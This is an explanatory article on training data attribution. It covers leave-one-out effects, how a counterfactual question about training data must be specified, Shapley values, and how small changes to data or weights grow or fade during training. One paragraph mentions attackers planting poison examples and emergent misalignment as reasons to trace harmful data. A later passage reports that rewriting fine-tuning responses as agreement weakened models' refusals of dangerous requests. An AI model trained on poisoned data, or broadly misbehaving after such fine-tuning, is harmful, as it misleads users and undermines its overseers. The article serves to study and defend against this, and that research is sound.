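# How one training example changes a model, and why the effect is hard to predict

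## What it means to ask how one training example changed a model

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect the behavior of a trained machine-learning model. Its central question is counterfactual: how would the model behave if one example had been missing from the data or had been different? Statisticians asked this about simple regression models decades ago. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the standard version of the question to work by R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg in 1982. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked it about deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current image classifiers and chatbots. The question is much harder to answer for these networks, mostly because of the way they learn.

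### Training in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the function takes text and returns a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training starts with random weights and improves those probabilities by making a great many small corrections to the weights.

For each correction the training program draws a batch, a small set of examples from the data. It computes the loss on each one, a number that is high when the model's prediction was poor. Language models normally use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list, with one entry per weight, of how steeply the loss would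 rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its entry brings the loss down. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the step in symbols; in words it is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average of the gradients over the batch

where the learning rate is a small number, such as 0.001, that sets the size of the step.

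A single example therefore enters training directly only as one term in that average, at the steps whose batch includes it. But every example adjusts the same weights, so a step on one example also changes the model's predictions about others. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier's loss on one photograph of a zucchini. A training step on another zucchini lowers that loss, and a step on a similar-looking picture with a different label raises it. A step on a picture of the inside of a car, labelled "sunglasses", also lowers it. They attribute this to the classifier having to attend to a small part of the picture to classify the sunglasses correctly, which also helps it classify the zucchini.

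Training is partly random, mainly in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A program draws these from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and data begin from the same weights and go through the same batches.

Large language models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses a huge, general collection of text, and fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to shape the model for some purpose, such as answering questions. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports the sizes for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model whose training data is public: about 3.1 billion documents in pretraining, 81 million in a middle stage, and 1.7 million in fine-tuning and related steps at the end. "One training example" may therefore mean a web page among billions or a sample conversation among a million or so.

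### The leave-one-out effect

To find out what an example did, one can train the model without it and compare. The comparison needs a measurement, meaning some number read off the trained model: its loss on a particular prompt, say, or how often it refuses a certain kind of request. The leave-one-out effect of an example is then

measurement with the example in the data − measurement without it, after retraining

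The second model, which training would have produced from the altered data, is called the counterfactual model. An example's effect on the loss is the loss with the example minus the loss without it, so an example that helps has a negative effect. If the loss on a prompt is 2.0 with the example and 2.3 without it, the effect is −0.3. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) subtract in the same order in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in their work means that the example helped.

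We can work through a very small case by hand, using a dataset of three numbers, 2, 4 and 9, and a model that has one weight and always outputs it. If the loss on an example is the squared distance between the output and that example, the output with the lowest average loss is the mean, 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all three numbers in every batch, gradient descent starting from 0 moves the output to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and gradually towards 5. Starting from 100, the output approaches 5 from above.

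If we delete the 9 and train again, the output falls from 5 to 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The leave-one-out effect of the 9 on the output is therefore 5 − 3 = 2.

No retraining was really necessary. If n examples have a given mean, their sum is n × mean. Taking out an example x leaves a sum of n × mean − x, spread over n − 1 examples. The change in the output on deletion is

(n × mean − x) / (n − 1) − mean = (mean − x) / (n − 1)

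For the 9, this is (5 − 9) / 2 = −2. Removing the 9 lowers the output by 2, so including it has an effect of +2. The same calculation gives effects of −1.5 for including the 2 and −0.5 for including the 4.

The three effects add up to zero, as leave-one-out effects on a mean always do, so a leave-one-out effect is not a number's share of the output of 5. The formula also shows that the effect shrinks as the dataset grows. In a dataset of a million numbers with a mean of 5, deleting a 9 would move the output by about four millionths. But the effect has no upper limit, because x can be any distance from the mean. Hammoudeh and Lowd show the same thing for a line fitted to points by least squares. In their example, the other points follow a clear upward slope, but a single stray point turns the fitted line almost perpendicular to that slope.

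We can also change an example instead of deleting it. If the 9 was a typo for 6, correcting it moves the output from 5 to 4. Koh and Liang treat this as a second version of the counterfactual question, and it is the more natural version for many practical problems, such as a wrong label or a false date.

The answer in this case is exact and unique, and finding it takes little compute. This is because each dataset has only one solution, there is a closed formula, and there is only one output to ask about. Neural network training has none of these features.

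The numbers 2 and 4 have one mean, and a model trained to estimate it reaches the same answer from any starting point. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a neural network's loss has many equally good low points. The one that training ends up near depends on the run as well as the data, so training twice on the same dataset can produce two different models.

The lack of a formula is a problem mostly because retraining takes so much compute. The direct way to get the counterfactual model is to train it, and doing this for every example in a dataset of n takes n + 1 trainings. This is feasible for a small model and a few examples. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making attribution more efficient, includes an experiment with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and only 1,024 training passages. Measuring the effect of 50 of those passages, with 50 seeds to average out the randomness, took 2,550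 training runs. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, covering every example would take more than three billion trainings of a model that is expensive to train once. Researchers therefore work mostly with estimates. The best known are influence functions, which approximate the effect from the gradients of a model that has already been trained.

Unlike the mean, which has a single output, a language model has a different output for every prompt. Deleting one document from billions will usually leave the model's general behaviour about the same, but it may still change the answer to one obscure question. We therefore have to specify a measurement before we can say how much an example mattered.

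### Why people ask

One reason to ask is debugging, since developers want to know which data taught a model to give a bad answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took 1,592 factual questions that their model had got wrong and searched the pretraining data for passages that seemed to have moved it towards each wrong answer. For 28.5% of the answers, they found passages that supported what the model had said, and many of these answers were not really mistakes. For example, the model was marked wrong for calling Ricky Gervais an actor because the answer key listed him as a comedian, though he is both.

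Another is credit. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists compensating the data's rights holders among the uses of attribution. But the leave-one-out effect is an awkward basis for payment. An article that repeats what forty other authors wrote may have an effect close to zero, because the model would have learned the same thing from the others.

Another reason to ask how an example changed a model is to find harmful data. Training sets are now too large to check by hand, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, and they contain wrong labels and outliers. Attackers can also plant "poison" examples to steer particular predictions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave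 much more widely. To repair such a model, someone needs to know which examples to remove, and so how the model would behave without them.

### Resemblance is not cause

Training text that resembles a model's output did not necessarily influence it. The OLMoTrace system finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and the 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about four and a half seconds. This is useful for checking where a phrase occurs, but Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the matching documents caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about a model that retrieves the training examples it represents most similarly to its own output, and says that a claim of influence would require estimating what retraining would do.

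The three numbers show why. The model outputs 5. Deleting the 4, the training example closest to that output, changes the output least, and deleting the 9, the furthest from it, changes it most.

Something similar happens in real models. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on short passages, each annotated with the facts it states, and picked 50 questions that the model answered correctly. They then removed passages from the data, fine-tuned again, and measured how much accuracy on those questions fell. Removing the passages most similar to the questions by BM25, a standard word-matching formula, cut accuracy by 10%. Removing the passages that stated the facts the questions asked about cut it by 12%. Removing the passages selected by TRAK, the attribution method the paper introduces, cut it by 34%.

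The authors suggest that a model may keep most of its answers after losing every passage marked as stating them because it can combine other facts (the largest pyramid is in Giza, Giza is in Egypt). It may also pick up a pattern of language, so that "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" helps it to call a person from Korea Korean. Errors in the annotations may explain part of the result too. The exact figures are not very stable. When Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the same benchmark, removing the passages that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by only 8%, but by 40% after they changed the loss that TRAK's gradients are taken from. Both experiments removed passages in groups, so neither measures the effect of a single passage.

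Chang and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with a model of 8 billion weights and 365 million pretraining passages. Retraining was infeasible, so they gave the finished model one additional training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Passages chosen by their attribution method raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those chosen by BM25, although BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. For the question of which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the method's top-ranked passage was a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. These results are indirect evidence about leave-one-out effects, because adding a step at the end of training differs from removing a passage from the start. They also found that the most influential passages for larger models were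 more often ones that state the fact.

A training example can even have the opposite effect from the one its resemblance to a test example suggests. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of 7s made it less confident that a certain test image was a 7.

Attribution scores don't reliably measure cause, because they are estimates and resemblance can distort them too. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented functions, such as one that always returns the same made-up value, so that only the documents describing a function could have taught the model its output. They then added decoy documents that used the wording of the test questions but described an irrelevant function. With the decoys present, TRAK in its standard form found almost none of the documents that had taught the model the answers. BM25 did well because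 the invented names occurred both in the questions and in the right documents. Several gradient-based methods recovered nearly all the right documents when they used a different loss and counted only the most relevant tokens in each document.

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test attribution methods on GPT-2-type models. They removed every sentence that showed a given grammatical construction or related to a given fact, then trained a second model on the rest to confirm which test items depended on the removed sentences. The examples that attribution methods scored as influential for those items were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or the fact.

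## What a counterfactual question about training data must specify

The question "What if this example had been absent?" is incomplete. Two people could remove the same example from the same dataset, retrain, and get different effects without either making a mistake. A complete question has to specify what to do to the example, what takes its place in the batch, what else stays the same, what to measure, and when in training to measure it.

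### What to do to the example

Researchers usually delete the example, but they can also make it count more or less in training. In *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effects of deletions, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give every training example a weight that multiplies its loss. In ordinary training every weight is 1. A weight of 0 deletes the example, and a weight of 2 makes it count double.

The model that outputs the mean of 2, 4 and 9 outputs a weighted mean when we change the weight of an example. Doubling the weight of the 9 raises the output from 5 to (2 + 4 + 18) / 4 = 6. Halving the weight lowers the output to (2 + 4 + 4.5) / 2.5 = 4.2, a fall of 0.8. Deleting the 9 lowers the output by 2, which is more than twice the effect of halving its weight. So even in this small model, we can't find the effect of deleting an example by scaling up the effect of reducing its weight.

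Another option is to change what the example says. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe how to test hypotheses about pretraining data this way. One of their hypotheses is that a model learns a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France". To test it, an experimenter could replace those documents, or edit a few words so that the two names no longer occur together. Editing is the more precise test, because replacing a document also removes everything else the model might have learned from it. In a study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions.

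We also have to say which occurrence of the example to change, because the same text may appear in the data several times and a training run may go through the dataset more than once. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of removing an example from one step of a particular training run. Large language models are often trained on each item only once, so for a document without duplicates this is the same as removing it altogether. If the document has duplicates, the other copies remain, and identical copies can have different effects because the model was trained on them at different points in the run.

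### What fills the gap

Suppose the deleted example belonged to a batch of eight, which now has seven. If the training program averages the gradients over seven, each remaining example counts for one seventh of the step instead of one eighth, about 14% more. If it still divides their sum by eight, the remaining examples count the same as before, and the step only lacks the deleted example's term.

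The program could also keep the batch full by pulling the next example forward. But then an example has to move forward from every later batch too, so all the later steps change. The measured effect would include the effect of regrouping the rest of the data. Using the same seed doesn't prevent this, since shuffling 999 examples usually puts them in a quite different order than shuffling 1,000 would. Wang and colleagues define their deletions so that one step loses a term and every later batch keeps the same examples.

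Substitution avoids the problem. Nadkarni and colleagues filled each gap with a document from another batch, which had the same number of tokens in more than 96% of cases. This compares the original document with its substitute, so the result depends on which substitute is used. In the three-number dataset, replacing the 9 with a 12 raises the output from 5 to 6. The 9 therefore lowers the output by 1 compared with a 12, although it raises the output by 2 compared with nothing.

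### What stays the same

An experimenter can save compute by keeping the early part of training and repeating only what follows. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, and train on the altered data from there. This is a reasonable way to study what a model learns from one stretch of data. But if other copies of a document came before the checkpoint, the restarted model has already learned from them, so this is a poor way to find out whether the model would have learned a fact without that document.

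A counterfactual question may also need to specify the data that come after the change. Normally these are the rest of the dataset, but some systems produce their own training data as they learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from the results of its actions, so what it learns now affects what it tries next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that this creates two separate questions, one in which the later data are replayed exactly as they happened and one in which the altered model collects its own.

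The two versions can give opposite answers about whether an observation helped. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses twice between two options with unknown payoffs, and explains it roughly as follows. The learner tries the worse option, gets a disappointing result, and therefore leans towards the better one in the next round. If we replay the second round unchanged, removing the disappointing observation seems to improve the final model. If we let the learner choose again without that observation, it explores less efficiently and ends up worse. Rege also proves that the gap between the two answers becomes very small when the learning rate is low and the learner never comes close to ruling out either option. With a fixed dataset, there is no gap because the later data don't depend on the learner.

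### What to measure, and when

Whether an example mattered can depend on how the same two models are measured. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a question. If removing one example lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss on that answer rises from about 0.05 to 0.60, but the model still gets the question right. If removing another example lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the answer is now wrong. The first example therefore has a much larger effect on loss, but only the second affects accuracy on this question.

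The answer can also depend on when the effect is measured. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) replaced one row of a 256-row batch early in pretraining. They found that the model predicted the new passage better 50 steps later, but they could detect no difference by the end. Someone debugging a released model needs only the final measurement, while someone studying how models pick up facts would also want the earlier one.

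### One model or the average model

The hardest choice is how to handle training randomness, meaning everything besides the data that varies between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish two questions. A single-model question is about how one specific model would have differed if the data had changed but the randomness had stayed the same. An average-case question is about how the models a training procedure produces would differ on average over that randomness.

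Both questions come up in practice. A company that wants to know why its released chatbot gave a dangerous answer has a single-model question, because it cares about that chatbot, not others it might have trained. A company deciding whether to buy a dataset for its next model has an average-case question, because it can't know in advance which of the possible models training will produce.

Ilyas and Engstrom show why most attribution methods can answer only the average-case question. Suppose a method takes a dataset and predicts a measurement of the model that training on it would produce. If we train many times on that dataset with different seeds, the squared error of the prediction is, on average,

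(prediction − mean output)² + variance of the output

where the mean and the variance are over training randomness. To see why, write the error in any one run as

prediction − output = (prediction − mean output) + (mean output − output)

and square both sides. This gives the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. The first part is the same in every run and the second part averages to zero, so the product averages to zero and only the squares remain. The average of the second square is the variance.

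Suppose training on a dataset gives a loss of 2.0, 2.2 or 2.4 on some prompt, depending on the seed, with equal probability. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.027. A method that predicts 2.3 has an average squared error of about 0.01 + 0.027 = 0.037. A perfect method would predict 2.2 and still have an average squared error of about 0.027.

Ilyas and Engstrom call the first term reducible and the second irreducible. A better method can reduce the first by bringing its prediction closer to the mean. But a method that uses only the data has to give the same prediction for all three runs, since the data are the same, and that prediction can't equal 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 at once.

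*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) likewise splits a retrained model's output into an expected output and noise from the run. It adds that all measurements of one model share the noise of a single run. Retraining once and testing the model on a hundred prompts therefore gives much less evidence than a hundred independent trials, because an unusual run can shift many of the results together.

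Fixing the randomness makes the second term zero. If both runs use the same starting weights, the same order of examples and exactly repeatable arithmetic, each dataset leads to exactly one model, so the output has no variance and a perfect prediction is possible in principle. But the question is now about a single seed, and its answer may be wrong for another. Suppose an example changes the loss on a prompt by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 under three equally likely seeds. The example lowers the loss by 0.1 on average, but raises it by 0.1 for the model trained with the second seed.

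Fixing the randomness also makes it more important to specify how the gap in the batch is handled. If deleting the example reshuffles the remaining data, the comparison mixes the effect of the example with the effect of a new order.

The single-model question is harder. As Ilyas and Engstrom point out, someone who could answer it perfectly for every seed could average the answers to get the average-case effect. But we can't work out from the average what happened in any one run.

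An average can also hide a large effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole range of outputs that training might produce with and without an example. In a small artificial problem, where networks learned a curve from a few points, removing one point shifted the average output most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run, so comparing only averages would have missed most of that point's effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that true leave-one-out effects vary with the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. It similarly recommends treating an effect as a distribution and checking its variance before relying on an estimate.

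### Effects that don't add up

People often want to know the effect of changing several training examples at once, such as all the articles from one newspaper. We can't find this joint effect by adding up the leave-one-out effects.

Suppose that only two documents in a dataset, A and B, could help a model learn a certain fact. The measurement is 1 if the trained model has learned the fact and 0 if it hasn't. In one case, either document is enough. In the other, the model needs both, perhaps because A names the village where a person was born and B names the country the village is in.

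| | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only A | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only B | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of B | 0 | 1 |
| Joint effect of A and B | 1 | 1 |

When either document A or document B is enough for the model to learn the fact, removing just one changes nothing. Both leave-one-out effects are 0, but the model loses the fact if both documents are removed, so the joint effect is 1. When both documents are necessary, the model loses the fact if either one is removed. Each leave-one-out effect is then 1 and their sum is 2, but the joint effect is still 1 because removing both documents loses the same fact as removing one.

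The difference comes from the interaction between the documents, which we can calculate as

output with both − output with only A − output with only B + output with neither

The interaction is −1 when either document alone is enough and +1 when both are necessary. The joint effect equals the sum of the two leave-one-out effects minus the interaction, so it is 0 − (−1) = 1 in the first case and 2 − 1 = 1 in the second.

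Real data often resemble the case where either document is enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related training examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. We would expect this when many documents repeat the same information. Leave-one-out effects are therefore a bad guide to what is safe to delete. If forty pages state a fact and removing any one of them has no effect, a model trained without all forty might not know the fact.

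Overlap of this kind can build up during a single run. Wang and colleagues derive an approximate formula in which later examples weaken the effect of an earlier one if their gradients are similar. In their example, an early text about quantum computing makes little difference to the final model if many similar texts follow, because the later texts could teach the same things. Its effect stays larger if few follow.

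Interactions can also make a second deletion partly undo the effect of the first. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) tested this on models that combine many decision trees, each of which sorts examples into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. For each of 100 test examples, the experimenters ranked the training examples by leave-one-out effect and deleted them from most to least helpful. On average, deleting the top two raised the loss on the test example less than deleting only the top one. The first deletion had already changed how the trees sorted the remaining data, so the ranking was out of date. Neural networks don't sort data this way, so the result may not carry over to them in the same form. But the general problem still applies, because each leave-one-out effect is defined with all the other examples present.

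### Shapley values

Shapley values are another way to give each example a number. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them for A and B, we add the documents to the dataset one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much adding each one changes the output.

Documents A and B each have a Shapley value of one half, whether either document is enough or both are necessary. When either is enough, A changes the output by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second. When both are necessary, those changes are 0 and 1, so the average is the same.

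This is attractive for dividing credit because the two documents, which did the same job, get equal shares that add up to the joint effect of 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that Shapley values satisfy several conditions that sound fair: an example that never changes the output gets zero, two interchangeable examples get equal values, and when two measurements are combined, their values combine in the same way. Leave-one-out effects also satisfy these conditions, but they don't add up to the total.

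But a Shapley value doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the document. A has the same value in both cases, although deleting it has no effect in one and makes the model lose the fact in the other. A publisher who wants a share of the revenue might reasonably ask for Shapley values, but an engineer who wants to know whether deleting A will fix a problem needs the leave-one-out effect.

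Shapley values also take far more compute. Calculating them exactly can require training a model on every possible subset of the data, which means more than a million models for 20 examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this catastrophic for datasets of any substantial size. Practical versions use samples or shortcuts instead.

### Deleting, up-weighting and rewriting the same examples

An experiment with language models shows how much an example's effect depends on what is done to it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 64,000 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset, each consisting of an instruction and a response. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used influence functions to estimate how much each example affected the model's tendency to abstain on 300 separate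 questions. They then picked the 1,600 examples with the most positive scores (2.5% of the data), which they call helpful, and the 1,600 with the most negative scores, which they call harmful.

They tested four changes to each set: deleting it, doubling its weight, replacing its responses with refusals, and replacing its responses with statements agreeing to help. For each change, they retrained from the same base model with a fixed data order. They repeated the experiment with four models of roughly one to seven billion weights, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

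The influence scores did not reliably predict the effects of changing the examples' weights. If they had, deleting harmful examples or doubling the weight of helpful ones would have made the models abstain more, and the opposite changes would have made them abstain less. Instead, the effects were weak and unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

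Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the experimenters replaced responses with statements declining to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
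| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with agreement to help made the models abstain less, and the effects in both directions generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. Rewriting helpful examples often caused a large shift early in training that then shrank, while the effect of rewriting harmful ones tended to build more slowly, so the two sets could rank differently halfway through training than at the end. When rewriting increased abstention, the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the harmful examples lowered the share of abstentions that were appropriate from 77% to 68%.

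Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a test of such requests, the model scored 0.84 with the original data, where higher is safer. Deleting or up-weighting either set left the score between 0.82 and 0.86, and the highest score came from up-weighting the supposedly harmful examples. Replacing the responses in the helpful set with agreement lowered the score to 0.42. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.63, so a good part of the damage came from the new responses, regardless of which examples had them. On another test, built from jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples did almost as much harm as rewriting the helpful set and more than rewriting the harmful one.

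It makes sense that rewriting did more than deletion, because rewriting also adds a new example. In the three-number dataset, changing the 9 to a 6 moves the output from 5 to 4. Deleting the 9 moves it from 5 to 3, and adding a 6 then moves it from 3 to 4. We couldn't work out the effect of deleting the 9 from the overall fall of 1 alone. Similarly, the large effects of rewriting show that the selected examples were good places to put new responses, but not how much the original responses had affected the model.

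The weak effects of deletion don't settle that either, because after each deletion the models still trained on 62,400 other examples and may have learned the same habits from some of them.

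## How a small change to the data grows or fades during training

Suppose we replace one example in one batch and leave the rest of the training run alone, including the seed. The replacement changes one term in the average that makes up that step's gradient, so the updated weights are slightly different. At the next step, the original and altered runs use the same batch but compute its gradient at different weights, so their gradients differ too. This continues at every later step, even if the new example never appears again. The effect on the finished model depends on whether the later steps shrink or widen the gap between the two runs.

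### How a gap shrinks or grows

In the model that outputs the mean of 2, 4 and 9, the effect of changing an example for one step fades. Suppose a 6 replaces the 9 once. The mean of that batch is 4 instead of 5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the output after the step is 0.2 lower than it would have been. Every later step moves the output a fifth of the way towards 5 in both runs, so the gap between the two outputs shrinks by a fifth each time. It falls to 0.16, then 0.128, and is about 0.02 after ten of these later steps.

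A different loss can make the gap between two runs grow. For example, a model with one weight, w, might have the loss (w² − 1)² / 4. This loss is lowest at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. The gradient is w³ − w, which is close to −w near the top of the hump, so a step there with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies w by about 1.1. If one run is at 0.001 and another is at −0.001, the gap between them grows from 0.002 to about 0.23 in 50 steps. The runs then settle at 1 and −1, leaving a gap of 2.

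Both cases follow the same rule. For a small gap,

gap after the step ≈ gap before the step × (1 − learning rate × curvature)

where the curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. For the mean, the curvature is 2 and the factor is 0.8. At the top of the hump, the curvature is −1 and the factor is 1.1. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, point out that a gap can also grow where the curvature is positive but very high, because the steps then overshoot. A real network has a different curvature in each direction in which its weights can move, so one step can shrink a gap in some directions and widen it in others.

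Language models usually train with AdamW or a similar optimiser. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and computes each step from both. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out how a small gap in the weights passes through this procedure. The gap changes the gradient, which changes both averages and therefore the step, and the step changes the weights again. Because the averages include past gradients, an altered example keeps contributing directly to later steps for a while. This may partly explain a result in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which followed a model's loss on individual batches during pretraining. The loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, not immediately afterwards, and then slowly rose again.

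### Weight distance and loss barrier

To follow a gap in a network with millions of weights, we need a single number for its size. The simplest is the weight distance. To compute it, we square the difference between the two models in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The runs that settle at 1 and −1 have a weight distance of 2.

Two networks can be a large weight distance apart and still behave identically. For example, a tiny network might have two units whose results it adds together. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by its outgoing weight. If the first unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has 4 and 3, an input of 1 gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14. Swapping the two units changes all four weights by 2, so the weight distance is √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4, but the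 network's output stays the same for every input.

Large networks have thousands of units that could trade places like this. They may also have directions in which the weights can move far while the loss hardly changes.

The loss barrier takes account of the loss between the two models. We mix the weights of models A and B in varying proportions, measure the loss of each mixture, and see how far it rises above what we would expect from A and B themselves:

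barrier = the highest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of
loss at (α × weights of A + (1 − α) × weights of B) − (α × loss of A + (1 − α) × loss of B)

For the runs at 1 and −1, the halfway mixture is 0, where the loss is 0.25. The loss is zero at both runs, so the barrier is 0.25. If two models lie in the same valley of the loss, usually called a basin, the barrier between them is close to zero.

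The barrier is not a perfect guide to behaviour either. Kwok and colleagues note that two networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers to individual examples. Networks that behave identically can also have a barrier between them. For example, averaging the weights of the original two-unit network and its swapped version gives each unit weights of 3 and 2, so an input of 1 produces 12 instead of 14.

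Researchers therefore sometimes try to match the order of two networks' units before measuring the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which this matching connected independently trained models by a path of low loss. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successes needed very wide networks with a particular kind of internal scaling. The first success with transformers, the kind of network used for language models, came in 2025 and allowed for other symmetries besides reordering. Reordering is less of a concern for two runs that share a seed, because they start with their units in the same order.

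### Changing a single weight

Ordinary training noise can send two copies of a network into different basins. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) describes early experiments in which copies trained with different batch orders nearly always ended up in different basins, unless they started from the same pretrained weights. But a different batch order disturbs every training step, so we can't infer from these experiments what a single small disturbance would do.

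Kwok and colleagues isolated that case. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and added a small perturbation to the weights of one. They trained both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random alterations to the images and exactly repeatable arithmetic. Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference came from the perturbation. One kind of perturbation followed the gradient of a randomly drawn batch, much like an extra training step, and another was random noise.

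In a small image classifier, perturbing one copy's weights at the very start of training by 0.01% of their overall size produced a large barrier between it and the unperturbed copy by the end, and changing a single weight was enough to do this. Matching up the units of the two copies afterwards didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching method might have found a path without a barrier.

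The same classifier soon became much more stable. Perturbations applied only 0.5% of the way through training led to much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training and using a wider network with fewer layers both reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not remove it.

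Results for pretrained models are mixed on whether a change to the data matters most at the start of pretraining and little during fine-tuning, as we would expect if this pattern were general. Image classifiers that had already trained on one set of pictures were generally far more stable when fine-tuned on another. In one case, perturbations of 0.001% and 0.1% both left the copies about 39 apart in weight distance, with a barrier that rounded to zero. But longer pretraining did not reliably make BERT, an early language model, more stable. On two of the five fine-tuning tasks, the version pretrained longest had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics problems. They suggest that a model may adapt so closely to its pretraining data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

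They also checked whether gaps grow exponentially, as they would if every step multiplied the gap by the same factor. A perturbation ten times smaller would then leave a gap ten times smaller at any given step. Neither weight distance nor barriers grew exponentially, and the curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. The cause is unknown. One possible explanation comes from the model with the hump, where the gap grows exponentially only until the runs approach their separate low points, and its final size doesn't depend on its initial size. Whatever the cause, we can't use a growth rate measured over a few steps to calculate how far apart two finished models will be.

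### Sensitive and stable periods in pretraining

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test during the pretraining of a language model with 77 million weights. They took copies of the model saved at different points in a 5,000-step run, perturbed the weights of a duplicate of each by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and continued training both versions on the same batches.

The result depended heavily on the training step at which the two copies started. From step 2,000, they disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time after 200 more steps. When each copy continued a set of prompts by always choosing its most likely token, only 0.8% of their continuations were identical. On a test of common sense about physical objects, 28 of 200 answers changed, though both copies scored 56.0% and their average loss was nearly the same. From step 4,000, the same perturbation changed none of the 200 answers.

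The average loss barely moved because the disagreements were mostly in places where the model gave two tokens almost equal probability. Some of the changed answers are improvements and others are mistakes, so their effects on a score tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out in generated text, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it.

These results complicate the findings from the image classifier, since step 2,000 is already 40% of the way through the run. With three seeds, the sensitive checkpoints fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the stable ones between 4,000 and 5,000. But much of the difference between sensitive and stable checkpoints may come from the size of the training steps. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how far apart the two copies' updates later became.

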